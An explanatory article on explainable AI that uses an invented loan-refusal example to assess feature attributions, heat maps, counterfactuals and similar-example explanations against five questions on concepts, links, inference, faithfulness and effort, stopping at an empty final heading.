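# What makes an AI explanation support a user's reasoning

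## Concepts, links and inference: what it takes to reason with an explanation

An AI explanation is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, of how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. Some explanations cover a whole model, and many cover a single output, such as a refused loan or a diagnosis. The field that designs and tests them is called explainable AI, or interpretability. It grew fast in the 2010s, as organisations adopted models too complicated for anyone to read directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications on the subject from the previous five years.

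An AI explanation can be a heat map over an image, a rule, a diagram or a paragraph of text. In any of these formats, it can be accurate and still leave the reader unable to predict the next case or tell whether the AI got the current one wrong. An invented example shows what else the reader needs.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and low debt, or has a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not). A woman with a high income, high debt and no guarantor applies, and the model rejects her application.

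She may want to work out whether paying off part of the debt would change the result, and whether her brother, who earns little, owes nothing and also has no guarantor, would pass. She may also want to work out whether the refusal is sound, given that the debt figure still includes a car loan she cleared last month.

Her questions about repayment and her brother are about what the model would output, so she could answer both correctly while thinking the lender's rule absurd. Whether the refusal is sound is a question about her case, and it depends on how much she really owes and whether a sensible lender would turn her down. Knowing the rule only partly helps her answer it, because she also needs facts the model never had. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, complains that explanations generally focus on how the AI decides and do little for people who have to reach their own decision. A clear,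 accurate explanation of a bad rule makes the model easier to predict, but it may also give the rule undeserved authority and so encourage over-reliance, which means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong.

### Three properties

Suppose the lender's letter reads "Fields 17 and 42 contributed most to this result." The applicant can't use this explanation because it contains no concepts. A concept is a unit of meaning that the user can recognise and reuse across cases, such as "high debt". Field 42 may well be the debt field, but she can't identify it in her own finances or her brother's.

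A better letter reads "The result depended on your income, your debt and your lack of a guarantor." This gives her concepts, but she still cannot tell whether a guarantor would be enough or whether she would also have to pay off the debt. She is missing a link between the concepts. A link states that one concept causes another, supports it, rules it out or is part of it.

The third property is that inferences along the links are correct. An inference is a conclusion that the user draws from an explanation but that the explanation does not state. "High debt leads to refusal" has the first two properties but not the third. The applicant infers from it that paying down her debt will get her the loan, which is true only because her income happens to be high. She also infers that her brother will be approved, which is wrong.

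The lender could have written: "Approval requires either a high income and low debt, or a guarantor. Your income is high, but so is your debt, and you have no guarantor." From this she can work out the result for herself, her brother, and anyone else whose income, debt and guarantor status she knows. If she doubts the refusal is sound, she at least knows which figure to dispute.

### Diagrams, and why form matters

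The idea of experimenting on a representation comes from the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce and Sowa's *Existential Graphs*, a Peirce manuscript with a modern commentary, defines diagrammatic reasoning as building a diagram to a general recipe, experimenting on it, noting the results, and making sure that the same experiment would turn out the same way on any other diagram built to that recipe. In a 1906 manuscript on the transcription site FromThePage, Peirce compares this to a general who sticks pins in a map to study how positions change from day to day. Experiments on the diagram serve the same purpose as experiments on real things in chemistry and physics.

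*Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) applies Peirce's account to AI explanations, using murmur diagrams for heart diagnosis as its example. The paper takes three things from Peirce: an ontology of entities and their relations, conventions for reading the diagram, and rules for experimenting on it. The ontology covers both concepts and links, while the conventions and rules make correct inference possible. Peirce also counted equations and sentences as diagrams, so the lender's last letter qualifies. Its entities are income, debt, guarantor and approval, related by "and" and "or". A reader can experiment on it by changing "no guarantor" to "guarantor" and reading off the result.

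Lim and colleagues also rate the common explanation formats. They rate ordinary charts and heat maps as having no rules, and freely generated text as having only implicit ones, so users must come up with the hypotheses themselves. They call this the interpretability gap. Because they are arguing for a format of their own, their ratings are better read as predictions than as findings.

Two formats can differ in usefulness even when their content is the same. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces Simon's distinction to a 1970s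 dispute in psychology over whether people have picture-like mental images.

Larkin and Simon argue that diagrams and sentences differ mostly in how hard it is to search for the relevant items and recognise them. A sentence about a line crossing two parallel lines implies eight angles without mentioning them, whereas a drawing of the lines makes the angles visible.

The loan model can take at least three informationally equivalent forms: the either-or rule in the letter, a table with a row for each of the eight combinations, and a points system that gives one point for high income, one for low debt and two for a guarantor, with approval at two points. The refused applicant has to search the table for a nearby row that ends in approval, whereas with the points system she sees at once that she is one point short. The merits of a format also depend on the reader. Larkin and Simon add that a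 diagram helps only people who know how to use it, which is why physics students who cannot yet draw inferences from force diagrams see no point in drawing them.

### Inference equivariance

Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, gave the demand for correct inference a formal version, which they call inference equivariance. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, then made it their definition of interpretability. Let m be the model, x an input, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

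τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left, one runs the model and translates its output into the user's terms. On the right, one translates the input into those terms and lets the user reason from there. Both must give the same answer. The definition concerns models, and an explanation matters to it because it gives the user a way to reason (h) and the terms to reason in (τ).

Suppose the applicant's file lists an income of 82,000, a debt of 45,000 and a 0 for guarantor. The model treats income as high from 60,000 and debt as high from 30,000. It outputs 0, which translates as "refused". The user can instead translate the file first, as "high income, high debt, no guarantor", and then apply the either-or rule. Neither condition holds, so she also gets "refused". With three yes-or-no concepts, she can check every case. The table shows this check for a reader who learned only that "high debt leads to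 refusal" and so expects approval whenever debt is low.

| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Model | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | no | approve | approve |
| high | high | no | refuse | refuse |
| low | low | no | refuse | approve (wrong) |
| low | high | no | refuse | refuse |
| high | low | yes | approve | approve |
| high | high | yes | approve | refuse (wrong) |
| low | low | yes | approve | approve |
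| low | high | yes | approve | refuse (wrong) |

The reader is right in five of the eight cases. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so the model counts as partially interpretable to this reader.

The translation can fail even when the rule is right. Someone who knows the either-or rule but thinks of 35,000 as a low debt will sometimes predict approval where the model refuses. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* addresses this by formally defining a concept as a set of labels paired with a set of objects. The labels are all those true of every object, and the objects are all those that satisfy every label. A translation is sound if the new label applies to the same objects as the old one. The lender's "low debt" and the user's "low debt" apply to different sets of people, so the translation is unsound even though the words are identical.

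A user can predict a model's outputs perfectly without understanding it. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)". For example, high income and low debt are interchangeable in the loan model's rule, so a user who mistook each of those two fields for the other would still predict all eight results correctly. But that user would advise the refused applicant to earn more, which would not help.

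The 2026 paper therefore adds three requirements. The model's concepts must mean what the user's concepts mean, the model must discard information irrelevant to the task, and its structure must be one the user can reason with. Whether a model meets the last requirement depends on the user. A student who can only add up weights can't reason with a rule that gives a yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, but a researcher who knows more kinds of functions can. Both can reason with the loan rule, as the points system shows.

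Checking every case soon becomes impossible. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2ⁿ of them, so a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible versions. At a billion checks a second, that is some 40 trillion years' work. (Barbiero and colleagues write that the number exceeds the atoms in the observable universe. It falls far short of the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰, but an image of 17 by 17 pixels would get there.)

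Concepts can reduce the number of cases a user has to check. Suppose the lender's file has a hundred fields, but the other fields add nothing to a prediction once the user knows the income level, the debt level and whether there is a guarantor. Then eight checks, one for each combination, cover all applicants. This is a strong assumption. If the applicant's postcode still affects the model's output after those three facts are known, the eight-row table will be wrong for some people, and the user won't be able to tell from the table.

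### Faithfulness and effort

An explanation's support for reasoning also depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually produced the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction. This may be worse than having no explanation. Likewise, if the lender's model actually rejects people by postcode, a letter about debt can have clear concepts and links and support many inferences, but they will all be about a rule the model does not follow, and the applicant can pay off her debt and be rejected again.

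Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies that rely on differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. One proxy is whether an explanation holds enough information to recover the thing it describes. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue against relying on this proxy in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They examine a method that turns a language model's internal state into English and scores the text by how well a second network can rebuild the state from it. A text can score well by identifying the state while describing it wrongly. Similarly, a clerk could retrieve the whole file on the refused loan from the label "Application 4127", but the label doesn't explain the refusal. Šekrst and Geld prefer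 intervention, in which researchers change the internal state that an explanation describes and see whether the output changes accordingly.

An explanation also has to be manageable. Barbiero and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's old estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Koon notes that people get round this limit by packing detail into chunks such as "pneumonia" or "inflation". A good explanation uses the chunks its readers already have. Writing things down also helps. Hoffmann (2007), in *Cognitive Conditions of Diagrammatic Reasoning*, sees the main purpose of Peirce's diagrams as helping people with situations too complex to handle in their heads.

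The effort a user can reasonably spend on an explanation depends on the time available, which for Doshi-Velez and Kim ranges from a quick decision at a bedside to the days a scientist spends with a dataset. Leaving things out saves effort but limits what the user can infer. If the lender's rule had forty conditions, a letter with only the two that decided this application would be easy to use, but the applicant could no longer work out much about her brother.

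### Testing by prediction

Since no one can check every input, researchers test how well people predict the model's outputs on a sample. In forward simulation, someone predicts the output for a given input, such as whether the brother would pass. In counterfactual simulation, someone predicts how the output would change if part of the input changed, such as whether the applicant would pass if she had a guarantor. Doshi-Velez and Kim described both in 2017, although their counterfactual version asked people what they would have to change to get a particular output.

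Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave the tests their now usual form, in which people predict the output for an input that the researchers have already edited. They added controls that earlier studies had lacked in whole or in part:

- The cases that people had to predict in the forward test were different from the cases with explanations, since an explanation often gives the output away.
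- People made predictions before seeing any explanations, to set a baseline.
- The model was right and wrong equally often, so that guessing the true answer did not pay.
- Everyone had to answer every item.

The study's 32 students gave over 2,100 responses on five explanation methods, using film reviews and census records. Only two gains were statistically significant. On the census records, LIME, which approximates the model around one case with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy from about 71% by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. In counterfactual tests, explanations that pointed to a similar known case added between 9 and 10 points to a baseline of 63%. The main results include about twenty comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one that looked significant. Perhaps the more useful finding is that students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations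 helped them, so asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them.

Later studies of language models refined the scoring. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a 2026 paper on counterfactual simulation, has a predictor answer with and without the explanation to measure what the explanation contributed. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) deals with cases where people disagree about what an explanation implies. In one example, an explanation compared two animals' lifespans to decide which could outlive the other. Some annotators thought this settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, while others pointed out that it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The paper therefore scores only the cases where the explanation logically entails an output for the new input. By that standard, "Fields 17 and 42 contributed most" does not entail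 an output for any applicant, while "High debt leads to refusal" incorrectly entails refusal for an applicant with high debt and a guarantor.

Both tests measure reasoning about the model. A person could get every prediction right and still accept a refusal based on an out-of-date debt figure. This is one reason some researchers hold that an explanation is useful only if it helps people verify the answer.

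### Five questions for any format

There is no standard list of the properties that make an explanation good to reason with. Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus on what interpretability is, and in 2026 Barbiero and colleagues were still arguing against the view, which they attribute to Murphy (2023), that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition. The properties that matter may also depend on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that faithful explanations were best for checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature. Robust explanations, which stay much the same across similar inputs, were best for counterfactual simulation, and sparse explanations were best for forward simulation under time pressure.

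The following five questions are a working synthesis of these literatures, and one can ask them of any explanation format:

1. **Concepts.** Does the explanation use units of meaning that its user can recognise and reuse in other cases?
2. **Links.** Does it state how those concepts relate to one another and to the output?
3. **Inference.** Can the user draw conclusions along the links that the explanation does not state, and are they correct?
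4. **Faithfulness.** Does it match what actually produced the output, and how does anyone know?
5. **Effort.** Can the intended user do this reasoning with the time, memory and training they have?

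## Feature attributions and heat maps

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The refused applicant's letter might list "income +0.083, debt −0.292, no guarantor −0.417". For an image or a sound, software usually draws the numbers over the input as a heat map, called a saliency map.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used methods. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

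### Shapley values for the refused applicant

Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and income, debt and guarantor are independent, each equally likely to take either of its two values. The lender's rule approves five of the eight combinations, so the average output is 0.625. The applicant's output is 0, so her three attributions together must account for the drop of 0.625.

We find them by revealing her details one at a time and noting how the expected output changes. If income comes first, her high income raises the expectation from 0.625 to 0.75, because the rule approves three of the four combinations with a high income. Her high debt then lowers it to 0.5, because the rule would now approve her only if she had a guarantor. Revealing that she has no guarantor lowers it to 0.

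The amounts depend on the order. If her debt and missing guarantor come first, the refusal is already certain and her income adds nothing. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its amounts over all the orders.

| Order of revealing | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, guarantor | +0.125 | −0.250 | −0.500 |
| income, guarantor, debt | +0.125 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| debt, income, guarantor | 0 | −0.125 | −0.500 |
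| debt, guarantor, income | 0 | −0.125 | −0.500 |
| guarantor, income, debt | +0.250 | −0.500 | −0.375 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 0 | −0.250 | −0.375 |
| **Average** | **+0.083** | **−0.292** | **−0.417** |

For n features, the general formula for the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output once the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With 20 features there are over half a million such sets for each feature, so in practice software estimates the values.

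Lundberg and Lee argue for this formula by showing that it gives the only additive attribution with three properties they consider desirable. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. The applicant wants to know what would happen if her own details changed, and none of the three properties concerns that.

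### Two lenders, one letter

Suppose a second lender uses a scoring model that starts every applicant at 0.625. It adds 0.083 for high income, 0.292 for low debt and 0.417 for having a guarantor, and subtracts the corresponding amount for low income, high debt or no guarantor. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.6.

The applicant scores 0 here too, and the average score is again 0.625. This model adds the features' effects together, so each attribution is that feature's own term, and she gets the same three numbers as from the first lender. But if she pays down her debt, the first lender approves her, while the second scores her 0.583 and refuses her again.

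The second lender rejects every applicant without a guarantor, since they score at most 0.583, while applicants with one score at least 0.667. Debt never changes the decision there, yet its attribution in the letter is −0.292.

The comparison is arguably unfair, because the first set of numbers explains a yes-or-no decision and the second explains a score. If the second lender had explained its decisions instead, the letter would have shown −0.5 for the guarantor and zero for the rest. The applicant doesn't have this context. If she knew that the first set of numbers described a decision, and knew the assumptions behind them, she could in principle recover the whole rule. There are 256 possible yes-or-no rules on three yes-or-no facts, and only the first lender's either-or rule produces exactly those numbers for her. The letter and the rule would then be informationally equivalent in Larkin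 and Simon's terms, but far from computationally equivalent, because she would have to search through 256 rules to get from one to the other.

### The impossibility theorems

Real models have many more features, most of them not yes-or-no, and users know much less about what kind of model they are dealing with. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that in such cases attributions can be no better than guessing for working out how a model behaves.

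The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the output minus the average output. With a linear method, the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model. SHAP is both, and so is Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough, which is easily true of neural networks, and that the data used to compute the average extends well beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

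The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a score that depends only on debt. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the score at the applicant's debt of 45,000 minus the average score. Two models can give the same score at 45,000 even if reducing the debt towards 40,000 raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. If their average scores differ, the second model can be changed at much higher debts, say above 100,000, until the averages match. The attribution for this applicant is then the same in both models, but the right advice for her about reducing her debt is opposite. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because attributions for a model that adds up separate effects can be worked out one effect at a time.

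Anyone who reads the attribution and has to say whether a slightly lower debt would raise the score will answer yes with some probability p. They will be right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. These always sum to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin.

The result applies to questions about how the model behaves near the input, about whether it depends on a spurious feature (one that should be irrelevant), and about what a person could change to get a different outcome. It doesn't apply to the question SHAP answers by construction, which is how to divide the gap between this output and the average among the features. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete and give the slope of the output at the exact input. A gradient is accurate for very small changes by definition, but the slope at 45,000 may not hold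 at 30,000.

The theorem shows that misleading pairs of models exist, but not how often training produces one. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study the same problem through what an explanation rules out. They start with the set of models the user considers possible, narrow it to those that match the output, and then to those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels. They find that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

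That fits the loan example, where the numbers were useful only to someone who knew what kind of model had produced them. As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or show that an explanation holds across a region around the input. They find it hard to imagine that explanations without something like this would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

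Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy: running the model again. Once the user has a definite question, repeated queries can answer it better than a complicated attribution method. The lender could find out in a moment whether a lower debt would get the applicant her loan by changing that field and rerunning the model.

### Where the model responded, and what it took that to be

Unlike the loan features, a single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a heat map's reader has to look at the bright region and decide what is in it. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that this need for interpretation is the problem with heat maps and text highlights, even when they are accurate.

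The analysis draws on research into how people explain one another's behaviour. Suppose a self-driving car crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h one, and at that speed a bump threw it off the road. A full explanation includes what affected the car's representation of the world (the sign and the debris), the representation itself (a 50 km/h limit), and outside causes such as the bump. It also needs a contrast, for instance that the car would have driven at 20 km/h with a clean camera.

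A feature attribution fully supplies only the first of these. In the car example, a heat map would highlight the speed sign, and a reader could easily conclude that the car had read the sign correctly and ignored it.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review, "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which a model labels positive. Suppose the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader may take the word as a reference to a country and expect the model to treat "Indian" the same way, while another may take it as a kind of food and expect the same for "fish". The highlight fits both readings, and a reader who guesses wrong will mispredict how the model labels later reviews. Similarly, a highlighted "she" might look like evidence that a model relies on gender when the model is only using the pronoun to find the noun it refers to.

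Heat maps also often don't show which alternative the model's prediction is being compared with. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that a heat map on a picture of a husky may explain why the model chose "husky" or why it chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", and the viewer usually can't tell which. Fur texture might separate those two breeds but be useless for telling dogs from cats. SHAP is clearer because it always compares with the average output, though a refused applicant would rather be compared with people who were approved.

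The folk-concepts paper presents an argument about what explanations leave out and includes no experiment on readers. It assumes that people treat a model as representing the world. It notes that many AI systems have no symbolic representations to report, so for those systems an accurate account of what was left out may not be a neat phrase like "a kind of food".

### Does a more accurate heat map help?

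*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the argument, although it was designed to answer a different question. Developers often rank attribution methods by faithfulness scores, assuming that a higher score means a better-informed user. The experiment tested that assumption on 200 people.

Participants saw wiggly lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Each line was a random walk with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added over 15% of its length. The random walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so people could not spot the important one by eye. A heat map highlighted where to look. For one group it covered the added peak or valley, and for the others the researchers shifted it sideways until it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then made predictions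 for 20 more without it.

There was no real AI. The researchers fixed the labels themselves, which is how they knew exactly how correct each heat map was.

| Overlap with the true region | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower with heat maps at 70% and 55% overlap than with perfect (100%) ones. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Faithfulness therefore mattered, but its effect looks more like a threshold than a steady slope, and a small gain in a faithfulness score may not help the user.

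Even with perfect heat maps, which showed exactly which part of the input the model used, and a rule as simple as "peak or valley", only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right. Many of the others stayed near chance. When Baer and colleagues asked everyone in this group what pattern the AI used, 31 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 6 found no pattern or described only the highlighting. As Jacovi and colleagues predicted, people knew the location but misinterpreted its meaning.

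Of the 23 good predictors, 9 described the wrong rule and 2 gave none, but a squiggle is hard to describe in words, so some of them may have learned a pattern they couldn't express. The study had no group without heat maps, so it cannot show whether the shifted heat maps misled people or just didn't help.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 70% overlap, where accuracy was close to chance, 40% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap.

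### How people predict a model from attributions

People do much better with named features and signed numbers, at least while the numbers are in front of them. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people do this, first by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs, and then in an online study with 335 people. The models used five features to predict wine quality, forest type or whether someone had a high income. Some participants saw signed bars showing how far each feature pushed the prediction towards one label or the other. Others saw unsigned bars showing only how important each feature was, and a third group got no explanation.

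The students used four main strategies:

- **Adding up the bars.** They judged which label had more total influence behind it. With unsigned bars, they had to supply each feature's direction from memory.
- **Matching on the important features.** They picked out the features with the biggest bars and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- **Matching on a fixed few features.** They decided early on that, say, vinegar taint mattered, and ignored both the other features and the explanation.
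- **Matching on the bars alone.** They looked for patterns such as "vinegar more important than alcohol means type 1", without checking the wine's actual values.

In the larger study, the researchers inferred which strategy each person used by fitting a cognitive model of each strategy to that person's answers. Everyone who saw signed bars fitted the adding strategy. Among those who saw unsigned bars, only 37% to 39% did, and 22% to 35% used a fixed few features, so they did not use the explanation they were given. Adding worked best, and matching on the important features usually came second, although it did poorly on the wine data.

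The accuracy figures show how much depended on having signed bars in view:

| Explanation | High income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars, visible | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Unsigned bars, visible | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Signed bars in training, then hidden | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Unsigned bars in training, then hidden | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| None at any point | 68% | 58% | 61% |

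The 95% accuracy on forest type may not reflect any understanding of forests or the model. SHAP values add up to the model's output by design, so anyone who can judge whether the red bars outweigh the blue ones can read off its answer. Hase and Bansal had kept explanations out of their forward test for this reason. Without the bars, accuracy on forest type fell to 57%, about the same as for people who had never seen an explanation.

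Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people trained with explanations tended to do better than the no-explanation group once the explanations were removed. But in their detailed tests, only one of the six comparisons with that group was statistically significant, the one for unsigned bars on wine. On this evidence, attributions help people reproduce an answer but teach them little about the model.

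Many saliency methods discard negative values, so their heat maps show only what supported the output. The CoAX paper suggests that this may make the heat maps harder to interpret. The drop from 95% with signed bars to 62% with unsigned bars on forest type gives some support for this, though participants in the study did not look at images.

### Spotting a suspicious feature

Attributions can be useful even if no one learns the model's rule from them, because they are quick to read and sometimes a glance is enough. If the applicant's letter included "postcode −0.4", she would have grounds for a complaint whether or not she could predict the next decision. The Sim2Real study mentioned earlier found that faithful explanations were best for this sort of check.

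SHAP attributions are better at showing that a model uses a feature, such as an applicant's postcode, than at showing that it ignores one. SHAP software usually computes the expected output by letting the unknown features vary independently of the known ones. With this method, if the model ignores postcode, fixing the postcode doesn't change the expected output, so its exact attribution is zero. A nonzero exact attribution therefore shows that the model uses postcode somewhere, though not necessarily for people like this applicant.

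A zero proves much less. For a model that adds up weighted features, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and xᵢ is the applicant's value. An applicant whose debt happens to be average gets a zero for debt however heavily the model weighs it. Anyone auditing a lender for discrimination would need to look at many applicants, and even then should treat attributions as a way to find problems and not as a certificate that there are none.

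### The five questions

1. **Concepts.** Attributions inherit their concepts from the model's inputs. "Debt" is something the applicant can recognise in her own life and her brother's. A pixel isn't, and a heat map leaves the viewer to name whatever the bright pixels show.

2. **Links.** Each feature has a link to the output, with a direction and a size. There are no links between features, so the "and" and "or" of the lender's rule disappear. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares weights and rules by testing what people can predict from each.

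3. **Inference.** Users can add the numbers up, but that only returns an output they usually have already. Whether a change to the input would alter the output depends on what kind of model it is, and the numbers don't reveal that.

4. **Faithfulness.** SHAP values do match the gap between the output and the average, provided the software estimates them well. They also depend on a choice about how features go together. Suppose postcode and debt are correlated and the model uses only debt. Letting features vary independently gives postcode a zero, but it may mean running the model on combinations of features that no real person has. Keeping the correlation avoids that, and can give postcode a share of the credit for something the model did with debt.

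5. **Effort.** Comparing five bars takes seconds. It isn't effortless for everyone, however: the CoAX researchers excluded 165 people, a third of those who started, for failing questions about how to read the display. Putting the numbers into sentences may make them easier to read but doesn't supply the missing links, and a heat map can demand expert knowledge, as when Lim and colleagues showed medical students heat maps of heart sounds.

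## Counterfactual explanations and similar examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the lender could tell the refused applicant, "If your debt had been low, we would have approved you." She could then see what would get her the loan, which she could not see from the attributions. The lender could instead show her similar past applicants and their results, and let her draw her own conclusions.

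The two lenders in the previous section sent her identical attributions, but their counterfactuals would differ. The first lender could tell her that low debt would have been enough, while the second would have to tell her to find a guarantor. Counterfactuals reveal this difference because the software finds them by running the model on altered applications, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

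### Searching for the smallest change

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, describe the usual method as a search for an input that is close to the original but on the other side of the model's decision boundary. If m is the model and x the application, one common version looks for the altered application x′ that has m(x′) = "approve" and the smallest distance

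d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

The distance is the sum of the changes to all the features. Dividing each change by the feature's range puts amounts of money and numbers of guarantors on the same scale.

Suppose debts in the lender's files range from 0 to 100,000. Cutting the applicant's debt from 45,000 to 29,999, just under the lender's limit, is then a distance of about 0.15. Adding a guarantor changes that feature from 0 to 1, its whole range, so the distance is 1. The search returns the lower debt, and she isn't told that a guarantor would also work, even if her mother would be willing to be one.

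A developer who counted changed fields instead would get a tie. Developers can also rule out changes that nobody could make, such as a lower age, or ask for several different counterfactuals. These choices matter because people often don't want the closest counterfactual. In a pilot with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that they preferred the closest one in only 64% of cases.

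### What follows from one counterfactual

The explanation "With low debt, we would have approved you" correctly links low debt to approval, but it leaves out the second route to approval, through a guarantor, and the condition that the applicant's income must stay high. Only some of the conclusions she might draw from it are safe.

| Inference | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "If I get my debt below 30,000 and nothing else changes, I'll pass." | Yes | This is what the letter states, once she knows what "low" means. |
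| "The model uses debt." | Yes | Changing only the debt changed the result. |
| "I have to pay off debt to get this loan." | No | A guarantor would also be enough. |
| "My brother owes nothing, so he'll pass." | No | His income is low and he has no guarantor. |
| "Once the debt is down, I can take a lower-paid job." | No | She would fail with an income below 60,000. |
| "My debt mattered more than my lack of a guarantor." | No | Changing either one would have reversed the decision. |

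Her three facts can combine in eight ways, and the letter gives the outcome for only two of those combinations, so 64 of the 256 possible rules fit it. The attributions, read with enough background knowledge, left only one rule. The counterfactual therefore gives her much less information, but she can use it without searching through the possible rules.

People read too much into counterfactuals. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people on explanations of a model that predicts disease risk. One explanation, for a high-risk patient, was that a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29 would have meant low risk, with a note that this was the smallest change that would reverse the result. A reader can infer from this that lowering the BMI alone would not have worked, but not whether glucose and BMI were the most influential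 factors.

Participants could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to statements like these, so guessing would have scored about 33%. They got 53% right when the counterfactual gave enough information to decide. Only 39% recognised that it didn't show which factors were most influential, though this was the best result of the four formats tested. People understood charts of feature importance better, getting 68% right on what the charts showed, but were more likely to draw conclusions that the charts didn't support.

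### Similar applicants

To find similar examples, software measures the distance from the applicant to each past case and displays the closest few, usually with the model's output for each. Suppose the lender shows her these three:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 79,000 | 28,000 | no | approved |
| Ben | 58,000 | 41,000 | no | refused |
| Carla | 85,000 | 47,000 | yes | approved |

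The table states no links, so she has to work out the rule for herself. At least three rules fit all three applicants and her own refusal, and they disagree about other people:

| Possible rule | Her brother (low income, low debt, no guarantor) | A low earner with high debt and a guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| High income and low debt, or a guarantor (the real rule) | refuse | approve |
| High income, and either low debt or a guarantor | refuse | refuse |
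| Low debt or a guarantor, whatever the income | approve | approve |

She doesn't know the cut-offs either. From Asha's case and her own, the limit for debt could be anywhere between 28,000 and 45,000.

Similar examples may not show a refused loan applicant what to change. If the lender's files contain hundreds of people who, like her, have high incomes, high debts and no guarantor, the three most similar to her will probably all have been refused too. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it always describes a case that would get the opposite decision. Similar examples can still help, as they did in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual tests.

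### A loan study of four formats

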